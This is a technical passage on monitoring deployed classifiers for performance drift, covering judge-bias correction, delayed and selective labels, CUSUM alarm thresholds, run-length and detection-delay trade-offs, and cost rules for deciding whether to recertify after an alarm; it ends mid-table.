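The experiments don't cover a judge that changes during monitoring, but the effect follows from the estimator. Suppose the system's true error rate stays at 5%, while an update makes the judge mark 13% of answers as wrong instead of 8%.

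- If the operator relies on the judge alone, the measured error rate rises from 8% to 13%, and a monitor with a 10% limit eventually raises a false alarm.
- If the operator measured the judge's bias once, at certification, and keeps subtracting three points, the estimate rises from 5% to 10%.
- If the updated judge grades both the checked and the unchecked cases, the estimate is 13% + 5% − 13% = 5% on average, as before.

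PPRM's correction therefore handles a changing judge if the same version grades both groups in each period. A change of version partway through a day could bias that day's estimate. The weight η may also be wrong for a while because it depends on the old judge's record, but this affects only the variance. An operator should still record the judge's version and regularly run it on a fixed set of human-graded answers, because a sudden drop in agreement would make the imputed labels less useful.

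### Late answers

If every correct answer arrives 30 days late, every alarm based on those answers comes 30 days later. The earlier CUSUM detected a jump in the error rate from 5% to 10% after 4.5 days, so it would take 34.5 days with the delay. At 1,000 decisions a day, the classifier would make about 1,725 additional errors before the alarm, instead of 225. Doubling the number of checks would save only about two days.

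Unequal delays also bias the estimate. Suppose customers report half of all missed frauds within two weeks, and the bank treats a payment as legitimate after 60 days without a complaint. The only recent unflagged payments with known answers are then frauds, so the model was wrong on every one. If the bank instead counts payments as legitimate after two weeks without a complaint, it counts only half of the missed frauds. It can wait 60 days for complete answers, or compare the frauds reported within two weeks of payment with the same figure for earlier weeks' payments. The comparison gives an earlier warning but assumes that customers report fraud as quickly as before.

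An early substitute for the correct answer can shorten the wait. Dolin and colleagues mention using 30-day hospital readmission in place of 90-day readmission, but warn that such substitutes can add noise and become less reliable over time. An operator could treat the 30-day result as an imputed label and correct it with complete 90-day results. But the correction would come from patients treated at least 90 days ago, so it would be unbiased only if the relation between the two outcomes had not changed since.

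PPRM has an extension for true labels that arrive only at every k-th step. Between those steps, it relies on a bound and an assumption about false suspects that are similar to those of Amoukou and colleagues. The guarantee then no longer holds for every kind of shift.

### Answers for only some decisions

The system's own decisions often determine which correct answers the operator sees. A lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a bank may investigate only flagged payments. In the earlier fraud example, the classifier flagged 100 payments a day, 80 of them fraudulent. If investigators check only flagged payments, they measure an error rate of 20%, while the overall rate is 5%. After the change of definition, the overall rate rises to 11%, but they still measure 20% because all the new errors are among the unflagged payments.

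The operator has to check some unflagged payments too, because checking more flagged ones won't solve this problem. It then has to weight the results by each group's share of all payments. With 25 random checks in each group after the change, investigators would find on average 5 errors among flagged payments and 2.5 among unflagged ones, a raw error rate of 15%. Flagged payments are only 10% of the total, so the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%. A lender can get comparable evidence only by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, and has to decide whether the information is worth the losses.

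Statistical correction works in some special cases, such as when labelled and unlabelled data differ only in their class proportions. For this case, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the labelled data to estimate how often the model gives each answer for each true class. It then uses these rates and the model's predictions on the unlabelled data to estimate the current class proportions. This wouldn't help the bank that checks only flagged payments, because its labelled data contain no examples of missed fraud.

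### Spending a fixed labelling budget

An operator who can check 50 cases a day has to decide which ones to check. Choosing at random is simplest, but checking a larger share of the low-confidence cases can give a more precise estimate of the error rate. Suppose the fifth of cases with the lowest confidence has an error rate of 20%, and the rest have a rate of 1.25%, for 5% overall. If the operator checks about 24 low-confidence cases and 26 of the rest, then weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all cases, the estimate is as precise as one from 83 cases chosen at random.

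This advantage depends on the confidence scores remaining informative. If the error rate in the confident group rises to 10%, the overall rate becomes 12%, and the same 50 checks give an estimate only as precise as about 43 random checks would. The estimate is still unbiased because the operator continues to check both groups. An operator who checked only the doubtful cases would miss the rise.

The operator can also spend money on a better judge instead of more human checks. In the PPRM experiment, using GPT-4.1 instead of the smallest judge triggered the alarm 59 steps earlier, which saved 59 human labels. GPT-4.1 graded about 7,200 answers before that alarm. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the prices of the two kinds of label and on how much harm a later alarm would allow.

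*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) criticises existing label-free methods for giving no guidance on how to use a limited number of labels. For gradual shifts, it proposes combining label requests with a performance estimate that includes a measure of its own uncertainty. Solozobov cautions that the smoothness assumption behind this estimate fails when the relation between inputs and answers changes abruptly.

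For the running example, a sensible division would be to use 40 checks a day on random cases and save ten in reserve. With the smaller daily sample, the CUSUM would take about 5.6 days instead of 4.5 to detect a jump to 10%. After 18 days, the reserve would hold 180 checks, enough to repeat the certification test on 179 fresh random cases as soon as a confidence estimate or an input-drift test raises concern. The 40 daily checks would continue in any case, because a new definition of fraud might not trigger either signal.

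## Setting the alarm threshold: false alarms against missed shifts

Every monitor described so far raises an alarm at a threshold the operator must choose. The right choice depends on how much each reduction in false alarms delays detection. The figures below assume 50 random checks a day with immediate answers.

### Average run length and detection delay

Let T be the number of checked cases until the alarm. The average run length is

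ARL = E∞[T]

where the subscript ∞ means that the change never comes. An ARL of 10,000 cases is 200 days at 50 checks a day.

The time to the first false alarm varies widely around the ARL, because a CUSUM that has run for a while has nearly the same chance of a false alarm every day. With an ARL of 200 days, the chance of a false alarm is 14% in the first month and 84% in the first year, and half of all first false alarms come within 139 days. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, argue that this variation makes it hard for clinicians to choose an ARL. They instead set the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period. They simulate many sequences without a change, record the CUSUM's highest value in each, and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold for a 5% probability. For the running example,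 a 5% probability over one year corresponds to an ARL of about 356,000 cases, or nearly 20 years.

The detection delay is T − ν, where ν is the last case before the change. Its average depends on when the change comes and how high the statistic is then. Lorden's and Pollak's definitions both take the worst change time, but Lorden's also takes the worst earlier data, while Pollak's averages over the earlier data. Xie and colleagues show that the two agree for CUSUM, because the delay is longest when the change comes while W is at zero. All the delays below assume that W is at zero when the change comes. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) points out that no procedure with a given ARL has the shortest delay for every change time. CUSUM is faster than Shiryaev–Roberts for early changes and slower for late ones.

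### Lorden's bound

In 1971 Lorden proved that, as the required ARL grows, the worst-case delay of any detector is at least about

ln(ARL) / D(f₁‖f₀)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per case after the change. For an error rate that moves from p₀ to p₁,

D = p₁ · ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) · ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

This is also how much a correctly tuned CUSUM rises per case, on average, after the change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) credits Lai with proving the same bound for Pollak's definition.

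*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit. Each case after the change supplies D nats on average. A detector that may raise a false alarm only once in 10,000 cases must first collect about ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, which takes 9.2/D cases. The paper studies how to detect when a language model starts to invent facts, and estimates that its 33 measurements supply 3.5 nats per token (a piece of text). This estimate may be too high because it ignores correlations between the measurements. Even if it is, a checked case in the running example supplies far less evidence, only 0.02 nats when the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

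### Delay in the running example

The table assumes an ARL of 10,000 checked cases, a starting error rate of 5%, and a CUSUM tuned to the new rate. One in 20 decisions is checked, so at a 10% error rate each check of delay means, on average, one more wrong decision than at 5%.

| New error rate | Nats per check | Checks to alarm, Lorden's formula | Extra wrong decisions | Checks to alarm, closer approximation | Extra wrong decisions |
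|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.0038 | 2,450 | 980 | 710 | 280 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 446 | 446 | 200 | 200 |
| 15% | 0.0703 | 131 | 262 | 75 | 150 |
| 20% | 0.1398 | 66 | 198 | 42 | 126 |

Small shifts take far longer to detect because the evidence per check grows roughly with the square of the rise. In this table, they also cause more wrong decisions in total before the alarm. A rise to 7% adds only 20 wrong decisions a day, but it continues for weeks before it is detected.

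The closer approximation gives much shorter delays than Lorden's lower bound because the bound is exact only in the limit of a very large ARL, and 10,000 is not large enough when each check provides so little information. As with the e-detectors, the threshold that guarantees the ARL, ln 10,000 = 9.2, is higher than a CUSUM needs. About 4.9 is enough in practice, because neighbouring starting points share nearly all their data and so are not separate chances of a false alarm. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give a similar example from surgery. With a normal death rate of 5%, their CUSUM for a doubling of the odds of death has an ARL of about 1,300 patients at a threshold of 2.9, whereas the threshold that guarantees that ARL is ln 1,300 = 7.2.

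The delay is approximately (c − 1 + e⁻ᶜ)/D(f₁‖f₀), where c is the number for which (eᶜ − c − 1)/D(f₀‖f₁) equals the ARL. For a CUSUM with an ARL of 325 days, this gives 4.5 days, matching the earlier result.

Lorden's formula predicts how the delay changes with the ARL much better than it predicts the delay itself. Raising the ARL tenfold, to 100,000 checks, adds ln 10/0.0207 = 111 checks to the delay in detecting a rise to 10%. The formula's figure goes from 446 to 557, and the closer estimate from 200 to 311. False alarms can therefore be made much rarer with little added delay. Raising the ARL from 200 days to nearly 20 years delays the alarm by only about three and a half days.

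Operators shouldn't copy a threshold from another system, because the threshold needed for a given average run length (ARL) depends on how often the monitored event occurs. Steiner and Woodall needed thresholds of 1.7, 2.9 and 3.4 to get the same ARL at death rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The threshold also depends on how well the operator can predict each case's risk. In *Deep Learning-Adjusted Monitoring of In-Hospital Mortality after Liver Transplantation*, a chart that used the average death rate needed a threshold of 2.4 for an ARL of 314 patients. With individual predictions from a neural network, a threshold of 1.8 gave an ARL of 333.

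### What breaks the calculation

#### Dependent cases

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors on the same day often share a cause, such as a faulty data feed. Suppose the true error rate varies from day to day around 5%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. A day's 50 checks then provide about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the ARL falls from 200 days to roughly three weeks.

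The variance of the daily error count in the archive can reveal this problem. It is 2.4 when cases are independent and 4.6 with this much daily variation. The remedy is to set the threshold by simulation, drawing whole days from the archive instead of single cases to preserve the dependence within each day. In the example, the threshold rises from about 5 to about 9, and the delay in detecting a jump to 10% grows from four days to about a week. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) extends the lower bound to such data by replacing D with the long-run average evidence per case.

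#### Seasonal cycles

The usual winter rise to 6.2% would trigger the monitor with a 200-day ARL in about nine in ten winters. Using the separate winter reference described earlier restores the ARL, but detecting a jump to 10% then takes about 340 checks instead of 200, because the rise from 6.2% is smaller.

Signals computed without labels can vary with the seasons too. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes one for forecasting models, and on weather data it rose and fell with the time of year. A fixed threshold on such a signal would either trigger an alarm every year or be too high to detect moderate shifts in the calm season.

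#### An uncertain baseline

If the classifier's true error rate at certification was 6% rather than 5%, the average run length (ARL) between false alarms falls from 200 days to about 45. Reducing the baseline's standard error from 1.6 percentage points to 0.5 takes 1,900 checks, or 38 days.

Even an accurate baseline can go out of date. Hubig and colleagues built charts from 2016 hospital data in Bavaria and applied them to 2017. The statewide rate of one complication in premature infants rose that year from 1.07% to 1.47%. An alarm caused by such a general rise is false if the chart is meant to judge the individual hospital, but not if it is meant to judge the level of care.

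The operator can instead treat every error rate up to the certified limit as normal, which removes the need to know the original rate but lengthens the detection delay. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves the matching lower bound for the delay. The bound replaces D with the smallest divergence between the new distribution and any distribution that counts as normal. For a jump to 20%, Lorden's formula then gives 207 checks if every rate up to 10% is normal, compared with 66 if only 5% is normal.

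#### Many monitors at once

Twenty independent monitors, each with an ARL of 200 days, together raise a false alarm about every ten days. Multiplying each monitor's ARL by 20 brings the combined ARL back to 200 days, but it delays detection of a rise to 10% by (ln 20)/0.0207 ≈ 145 checks, or about three days.

A long ARL doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) considers a user who waits for the first alarm and then reports which streams have changed. If no stream ever changes, a monitor with a finite ARL still raises an alarm eventually, and every change reported is false. The paper therefore divides the error by the expected monitoring time. To keep the expected share of false reports below 10% over an average monitoring time of 18,250 cases, the user sets α to 0.1/18,250.

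The method runs one e-detector per stream and lowers the alarm threshold when several streams show evidence of a change. With 20 streams, if only one shows evidence, its e-detector has to reach 20/α before the method reports a change. If five show evidence together, each e-detector needs to reach only 4/α. The streams may depend on one another, as long as each e-detector remains valid when the user can see all the streams.

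The evidence is less clear for the Bonferroni correction, a simpler method that divides the significance level by the number of inputs tested. Singh reports that it substantially reduced false alarms, but the published tables list the same number with and without it. The corrected level of 0.007 also fits seven inputs, while the data had 14.

### Missed shifts

An average delay doesn't show how often the alarm comes too late. In the running example, detecting a jump to 10% takes 200 checks on average, or four days, but about one alarm in 20 takes more than 420 checks. If an alarm is useful only within five days of the change, the monitor misses about a quarter of such jumps, compared with about 2% if the limit is ten days.

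In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025), the operator fixes the monitoring period and the acceptable probabilities of a false alarm and a late detection. For a one-year period and 5% for each probability, the paper's lower bound on the time allowed for detection is about 250 checks for a jump to 10%. Like Lorden's, this bound is exact only in the limit, so the figure is a rough guide.

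#### Too few labels

Hubig and colleagues simulated monitoring charts for hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 patients a year for each quality measure. Detection was best at a large hospital where 19% of hip-fracture patients normally waited more than 24 hours for surgery. When the odds of such a wait tripled, the chart detected the deterioration within the year 99% of the time. Most charts did much worse, and those for small hospitals usually raised no alarm. No threshold solves this, because one low enough to detect the change also makes false alarms common. The operator has to collect more labels, pool similar sites or accept a longer monitoring period. Small shifts need many labels even in busy systems. Priye and colleagues report a monitor that caught a small conditional shift only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 cases.

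#### Slow drift

A CUSUM with a fixed reference detects slow drift fairly well, but an operator can undo this by updating the reference. Suppose the error rate rises by 1.5 points every quarter. Each quarter the monitor raises an alarm, and the operator judges the rise benign and makes the new rate the reference. After four quarters the error rate is 11%, above the certified limit of 10%, although no single rise came near the tolerance of five points. A second monitor that always compares the error rate with the certified limit prevents this.

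Slow drift can also invalidate the guarantee of a confidence sequence that uses all past data. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a tool that compares two versions of a model on live traffic. In simulations, its interval failed to contain the moving average in 6.4% of cases under smooth drift and 15.9% under sudden bursts. Restarting the interval on a sliding window cut the miss rate to 0.01% under smooth drift, but it was still 6.5% under bursts. A window also contains less data, so the intervals are wider.

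#### Harm in a subgroup

Suppose a new form design raises the error rate from 5% to 50% for a group of applicants that makes up 2% of cases. The overall rate rises only to 5.9%. The monitor on the overall rate takes about 50 days to raise an alarm, and the operator may then dismiss the increase as benign.

A separate CUSUM for the group receives only one check a day, but each error is strong evidence of a shift. The divergence is 0.83 nats per check, so with an ARL of 200 checks, again 200 days, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about six days. If the operator watches 50 such groups and multiplies each ARL by 50, the delay grows to about 11 days, which is still much faster than the overall monitor. However, a separate CUSUM works only for groups that the operator has defined in advance, and it would take far longer to detect a smaller rise in the group's error rate.

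### Testing a monitor on old data

All these calculations rest on approximations, so the operator should test the finished monitor on archived data before relying on it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a frozen model and its checked cases from a period in which performance was stable. Run the monitor on them exactly as in live operation, including any delay before the answers arrive.
2. Create longer streams by drawing whole days at random from that period, and run the monitor on each stream until it raises an alarm. The average length is the ARL.
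3. Insert a shift of known size at a random point and record the delay. Turning one in 19 correct answers into errors raises the error rate from 5% to 10%.
4. Repeat this with more realistic shifts, such as a larger share of the rare class, a gradual rise or a fault in one subgroup.
5. Set the threshold on one part of the archive and confirm the results on a later part.

The second step is necessary because a single replay contains too few false alarms to estimate the ARL reliably. A year of data contains about 18,000 checked cases, in which a monitor with an ARL of 10,000 raises about two false alarms. With 1,000 simulated streams, the standard error of the ARL is about 3%. Singh ran five 30-day repetitions for each setting. Those 150 days are enough to identify a detector that raises alarms daily, but not to measure an ARL of 200 days. Drawing days at random also removes seasonal patterns,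 so the operator should repeat the test for each season.

*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) gives a useful scoring rule from a study of faulty sensors. Only the first alarm for each sensor counts, because that alarm sends out a repair crew. An alarm before the fault begins counts as false, even if the sensor fails later. The study compares methods by their average delay and false-alarm rate at the same rate of missed alarms. Otherwise, a monitor could look fast only because its slow detections became misses and were left out of the average delay.

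Steiner and Woodall used injected changes to compare a CUSUM with a chart popular among surgeons, which adds up expected minus actual deaths. They simulated 10,000 charts for each scenario. In one scenario, the death rate was 10% except for patients 94 to 99, who all died. At patient 100, every CUSUM was above its threshold, but only 32% of the surgeons' charts were outside their limits. A good record raises the total on the surgeons' chart, which can hide a later run of deaths.

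In another scenario, the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after 100 patients. By patient 200, only 12% of the CUSUMs were above the threshold. The charts were tuned to detect a doubling of the odds, or a death rate of about 18%. Tuning them to the actual rise would have increased that share only to 15%, so the poor result was mostly due to the small number of patients.

Injected shifts are usually simpler than real ones. Errors added at random are independent of one another, while a real fault may affect only some inputs or come and go. Shuffling the data before adding a change, as in the benchmark by Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, gives full control over the change but removes the dependence over time and the seasonal patterns that cause many false alarms in practice. If the archive contains a real past incident, it is a valuable extra test.

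### Choosing a threshold from costs

*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes the usual aim as minimising the average loss from delay under a limit on the loss from false alarms. If the operator can put both losses in money, the two can go into one sum. Let A be the ARL in checks, C the cost of a false alarm, L the cost of each check's worth of delay, and r the probability per check that a harmful change begins. With Lorden's formula for the delay, the average cost per check is

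C/A + r · L · ln(A)/D

The cost is lowest at

A = C · D/(r · L)

The error in Lorden's formula is nearly the same at every ARL, so it barely affects where the minimum lies.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $50, a false alarm costs $2,000 in fresh checks and staff time, and the error rate jumps to 10% once every two years, or every 36,500 checks. Each check of delay adds one wrong decision, so L is also $50. The best ARL is 2,000 × 0.0207 × 36,500/50, or about 30,000 checks, which takes 600 days. The table uses the closer approximation for the delay.

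| ARL | False alarms, cost per year | Delay, cost per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | $14,600 | $3,450 | $18,050 |
| 200 days | $3,650 | $5,050 | $8,700 |
| 600 days | $1,200 | $6,350 | $7,550 |
| 2,000 days | $350 | $7,800 | $8,150 |

The total cost changes little for ARLs between 200 and 2,000 days, so the choice doesn't require an accurate value of r, which nobody has. If harmful changes were three times as frequent as assumed, the best ARL would be 200 days, but an operator who had chosen 600 would pay only about 8% more than necessary. Setting the threshold too low costs more here than setting it too high. It may also cost more than the table shows, because engineers start to ignore a monitor that is often wrong.

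If errors were much more harmful, with each wrong decision costing $5,000, the formula would give an ARL of about 300 checks, or six days. An operator would then do better to pay for more checks each day, which shortens the detection delay without raising the false-alarm rate per check.

*RESCUE* (2026) did a similar calculation for robots. Its monitors watch a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and an alarm stops the robot and resets the task. A failed attempt lasts 220 steps, so stopping one early saves time. But the false alarms came, on average, at about step 62 of attempts that would have succeeded after roughly 116 to 129 steps, and each reset discarded the work done up to that point.

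In one setting, a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would still make each completed task more expensive if it raised false alarms on more than about 10% of successful attempts. The tested rule raised them on 9.68%, but it still made completed tasks more expensive because it missed some failures and recognised others late. Its designers had chosen the rule to give a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation data, and on new data the rate was 7.25%. A conventional target such as 5% may therefore be too high for one system and needlessly strict for another, depending on what the operator does after an alarm.

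## After an alarm: deciding whether to recertify

After an alarm, the operator should take five steps before recertifying: check for a fault in the data, determine when the change happened, find which cases it affects, measure the current error rate on fresh cases, and compare that rate with the certified limit. For the classifier in the running example, these steps take a few days.

### How often an alarm is real

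Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it rarely raises false alarms, because harmful shifts are rare too. Suppose a harmful shift occurs every two years and the monitor always detects it. If the monitor also raises a false alarm every 200 days, it raises 3.65 false alarms for each real one, so 1/(1 + 3.65) ≈ 22% of its alarms are real.

The last two columns of the table add the result of repeating the certification test on 179 fresh cases, assuming that a real shift is a jump in the error rate to 10%. The model fails the test 95% of the time after such a shift, compared with 19% if the error rate is still 5%.

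| One false alarm every | Alarms that are real | Real, if the fresh test fails | Real, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 22% | 58% | 2% |
| 600 days | 45% | 80% | 5% |
| 2,000 days | 73% | 93% | 14% |

Benign shifts also trigger alarms, which lowers the share of alarms caused by a harmful shift. With the 200-day setting and no separate reference for winter, the usual winter alarms would reduce that share from 22% to about 16%.

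In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) describes a replay of 590,000 archived card transactions in which almost all the alarms were false. Of the 428 inputs, 190 differed significantly between the first and second halves of the data, yet the fraud model did not consistently get worse. ADWIN, which monitored the model's errors, used its whole allowance of retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which makes the error stream volatile. A bank that retrained at every such alarm in live use would have no retrainings left for a real shift.

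### Checking for a data fault

The investigation starts with data faults because they are quick to check and retraining is the wrong response to them. If a broken feed fills a field with zeros, a retrained model is fitted to those zeros and goes wrong again as soon as someone repairs the feed.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, flag an input if its mean or variance moves more than three standard deviations from its baseline, if too many values are missing, or if it freezes at one value. After testing on real streams, they made the permitted length of a constant run depend on the input's history, because some inputs are normally constant for long periods. They also added a check on the typical step between successive values, because a fault that replaces readings with random ones from the usual range can leave the mean and variance almost unchanged.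 Only data that pass the checks can update the baseline, which would otherwise drift towards the fault.

Leest and colleagues list six common faults: a missing field, a failed join between tables, an out-of-date snapshot, a delayed event stream, a changed lookup table and a new version of the processing code. An operator can recognise them from routine records, such as the age of each snapshot or whether each join succeeded. These records don't show how much a fault matters, so Leest and colleagues propose a test that works without current answers:

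1. Take old cases with known answers.
2. Damage them in the same way as the live data. If age is missing from 60% of live records, delete it from 60% of the old ones and fill the gaps as the pipeline does.
3. Give more weight to old cases that resemble current ones, judging only by inputs that the fault doesn't affect.
4. Run the model on these cases and score it against the known answers. The score estimates current performance.
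5. Repeat the test with one fault left out. The difference between the scores estimates the gain from repairing that fault.

On twelve benchmark datasets with simulated missing data, this estimate of accuracy was off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 points for assuming no change and 2.6 for importance weighting. On data from the music service, the estimate was off by 3.0 points, compared with 13.5 for assuming no change and 4.9 for importance weighting. The method was not always the best, and most of the experiments assumed that the operator had already identified every fault. With a tolerance of five points, an average error of two or three points is small enough for ranking repairs but too large for deciding whether a certificate still holds.

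Leest and colleagues also replayed twelve weeks of the music service's data with five added faults. In week 6, many profile joins failed, but repairing them would have helped little, and repairing a changed payment lookup would have helped most. In week 12, refreshing an old activity snapshot would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, which was already in the original data and coincided with a near doubling of cancellations. Correct answers took 37 days to arrive, so an operator relying on these estimates would have found that shift more than a month late.

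The checkers can also cause an alarm. If a new checker applies a stricter standard, the measured error rate rises even though the classifier works as before. The operator can test for this by mixing some unmarked, already checked cases into the day's checks and comparing the new answers with the old ones.

### Dating the change

The CUSUM already provides a first estimate of when the change happened, which is the first case after its statistic W was last at zero. In the earlier sequence of 60 checked cases, W was last at zero at case 44, so the best estimate is that the change came at case 45.

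This estimate is rough when each case carries little evidence. For a jump from 5% to 10% at 50 checks a day, the 95% margin is about six days either way, even with plenty of data on both sides of the change. The unchecked inputs can give a much more precise date if the cause is visible in them. For example, a sudden rise in new accounts from 10% to 35% of cases can be dated to within about 30 cases, or less than an hour.

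Offline segmentation looks back over the whole record and can find several changes at once. It divides the record into segments, each with its own constant error rate, and minimises

Σ C(segment) + β · (number of changes)

For a segment with m cases and E errors, the cost C measures how poorly a constant rate fits:

C = −2 · [E · ln(E/m) + (m − E) · ln(1 − E/m)]

Every extra segment improves the fit, so the penalty β is needed to prevent the method from inventing changes. A common choice for n cases is β = 2 ln n. The lowest total cost F(t) for the first t cases follows from the earlier ones:

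F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(cases s + 1 to t) + β]

Here s is the last case before the most recent change. In 2012, Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published PELT (pruned exact linear time), which speeds up this search. Once F(s) + C(cases s + 1 to t) is at least F(t), s can never again be the best place for the most recent change, so PELT drops s. If changes occur regularly throughout a long record, the computing time grows only in proportion to the record's length.

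Suppose the record has 250 errors in 5,000 cases, then 50 errors in the next 500. Splitting the record at the jump improves the fit by 18.3, just more than the penalty of 17.2, so PELT reports a change. After only 225 cases at the higher rate, with 23 errors, the improvement would be 9.5 and PELT would report no change. The CUSUM typically raises its alarm at about this point, so an operator who runs PELT the same day and finds no change shouldn't take that as proof of a false alarm.

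The estimated date of the change helps the operator search the change log. If the estimate is 3 March, the operator should check every software release, supplier change and new rule from 25 February to 9 March. The date also determines which past decisions need review and which data are suitable for retraining. Sadeghian and colleagues train only on cases after the estimated change, and they measure the old accuracy over a reference period that ends 200 cases before it. Without this gap, some shifted cases could fall into the reference period and make the loss of accuracy look smaller. They admit that a fixed gap is too short when detection is very slow.

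### Finding which cases changed

A test on each input, or a domain classifier, can show where recent cases differ from those at certification. For the errors themselves, the operator can split the rise into two parts:

rise = Σ (new share − old share) · old error rate + Σ new share · (new error rate − old error rate)

The change in the overall error rate can be split into two sums over groups of cases. The first is the effect of a different mix of cases, and the second is the effect of the classifier doing worse within groups. Suppose new accounts grow from 10% to 20% of cases while their error rate rises from 23% to 35%, and the error rate on older accounts rises from 3% to 3.75%. The overall rate then rises from 5% to 10%, with 2 points due to the mix and 3 due to higher error rates within groups.

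Such a breakdown needs more data than the overall rate does. A sample of 179 cases would contain only about 36 new accounts, so the standard error of their 35% error rate is 8 points and the rise from 23% could be due to chance. Comparing many groups also produces more false findings, so it makes sense to check extra cases from the suspicious group before attributing the problem to it.

### Measuring the current error rate

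The operator shouldn't estimate the current error rate from the cases that triggered the alarm. A CUSUM tuned to 10% crosses its threshold only when the cases since the statistic was last zero fit an error rate of 10% much better than 5%. Even in a false alarm, then, these cases show an error rate of 10% or more and look almost the same as they would after a real jump.

A fresh random sample avoids this bias. With the reserve of checks set aside earlier, the operator can have 179 new cases checked in a day. There are three possible results:

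- With 11 errors or fewer, the classifier passes the certification test again.
- With 26 errors or more, the error rate is above 10% at the 5% significance level.
- With 12 to 25 errors, the sample proves neither. A classifier with an error rate of exactly 10% gets such a result about 92% of the time.

In the third case the operator needs more checks. Until they are done, it would be wrong to cite the certificate as proof of current performance. If the operator has just repaired a data fault, the sample should contain only cases from after the repair.

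### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Effect in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The fresh sample passes and no cause turns up | The monitor restarts from zero |
| Add human review | The cause is unknown, or the operator needs more checks | Reviewing the least confident fifth means 200 cases a day |
| Narrow the permitted use | The harm is confined to one group | If new accounts make up 35% of cases, people decide 350 a day |
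| Recalibrate | The mix of classes has changed, but each class looks the same as before | The operator adjusts the probabilities or the decision threshold |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and answers has changed | The operator needs new correct answers |
| Withdraw | The harm is serious and has no quick remedy | People or an older model make all 1,000 decisions a day |

Human review is quick to introduce, but it relies on confidence scores to select the cases to review. In the earlier example, the least confident fifth of cases contained 80% of the errors. If the definition of fraud changes, many of the new errors may be high-confidence ones that reviewers never see. Narrowing the classifier's use avoids this weakness if the harmful group is easy to recognise. The classifier's error rate is 3% when new accounts are excluded.

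Retraining can take a long time when checks are scarce. Sadeghian and colleagues wait for at least 1,890 labelled cases from after the change, which would take 38 days at 50 checks a day. If the definition has changed, the bank could instead relabel old payments under the new rule, because the payments themselves have not changed.

Going back to an older model helps if the latest retraining caused the problem, but not if the deployment data has changed, because the older model was validated on even older data. Recalibrating or retraining the model produces a different system, which the old certificate doesn't cover.

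### A cost rule for recertifying

Recertifying is worth its cost K if

q · s · n · c · H > K

where q is the probability that the harmful shift is real, s the share of extra errors that the response would remove, n the number of extra wrong decisions a day, c the cost of each, and H the number of days until the next scheduled review, when the operator would find the problem anyway.

Suppose the error rate has jumped from 5% to 10%, so n is 50. A wrong decision costs $50, the next review is 90 days away, and retraining and recertifying would cost $60,000 and remove 80% of the extra errors. The expected saving is then q · $180,000, so recertifying pays if q is more than one third. The alarm alone, with a false-alarm interval of 200 days, gives a q of 22%, which is too low. If the fresh sample also fails, q is 58% and the expected saving is $104,000, which exceeds the $60,000 cost.

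The table changes one input at a time, except in the last row, which changes two.

| Situation | Expected saving | Worth $60,000? |
|---|---|---|
| As above, after a failed fresh test | $104,000 | Yes |
| Fresh test not yet run | $39,000 | No |
| Fresh test passed | $3,000 | No |
| Next review in 30 days | $35,000 | No |
| Response removes only 40% of the extra errors | $52,000 | No |
| A wrong decision costs $20 | $42,000 | No |
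| A wrong decision costs $500, fresh test not yet run | $387,000 | Yes |

The fresh test is therefore valuable when errors are fairly cheap. Recertifying after every alarm would lose about $21,000 per alarm on average. Spending $2,000 on the test first and recertifying only if the system fails it would gain about $13,600. When errors are very expensive, the operator should start protective measures at once and run the test in parallel.

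The least certain input is probably s, because nobody knows how good a new model will be until they train it. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) suggests comparing the deployed Bayesian model with a continually updated shadow copy. The gap between them indicates how much predictive value the operator loses by waiting to retrain. The paper does not offer this comparison as a replacement for drift detection.

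The rule covers only whether to pay for a new certificate. If the fresh sample shows an error rate above 10%, the old certificate no longer describes the classifier, even if replacing it would cost more than it saves.

### Controllers that choose the response

Some recent systems choose the response automatically. Sadeghian and colleagues' system, RAR (retrain, alert or roll back), retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough new cases have labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If one of the last two conditions fails, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model first handles 20% of cases, then all of them, while the old one stays ready for a rollback. The new model becomes permanent only if it beats the old one by a large enough margin on cases where just one of them is right. If the new model is right on 30 of these cases and the old one on 20,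 the score is (30 − 20)/√50 = 1.4, above the required 1.

They tested RAR on eight public data streams and five streams with added drift or faults. The table gives average ranks among six policies, where 1 is best. A retraining "cost" of 100 means one retraining counts as much as 100 wrong predictions.

| Cost of retraining | Never retrain | Retrain on a schedule | Retrain at every ADWIN alarm | RAR |
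|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
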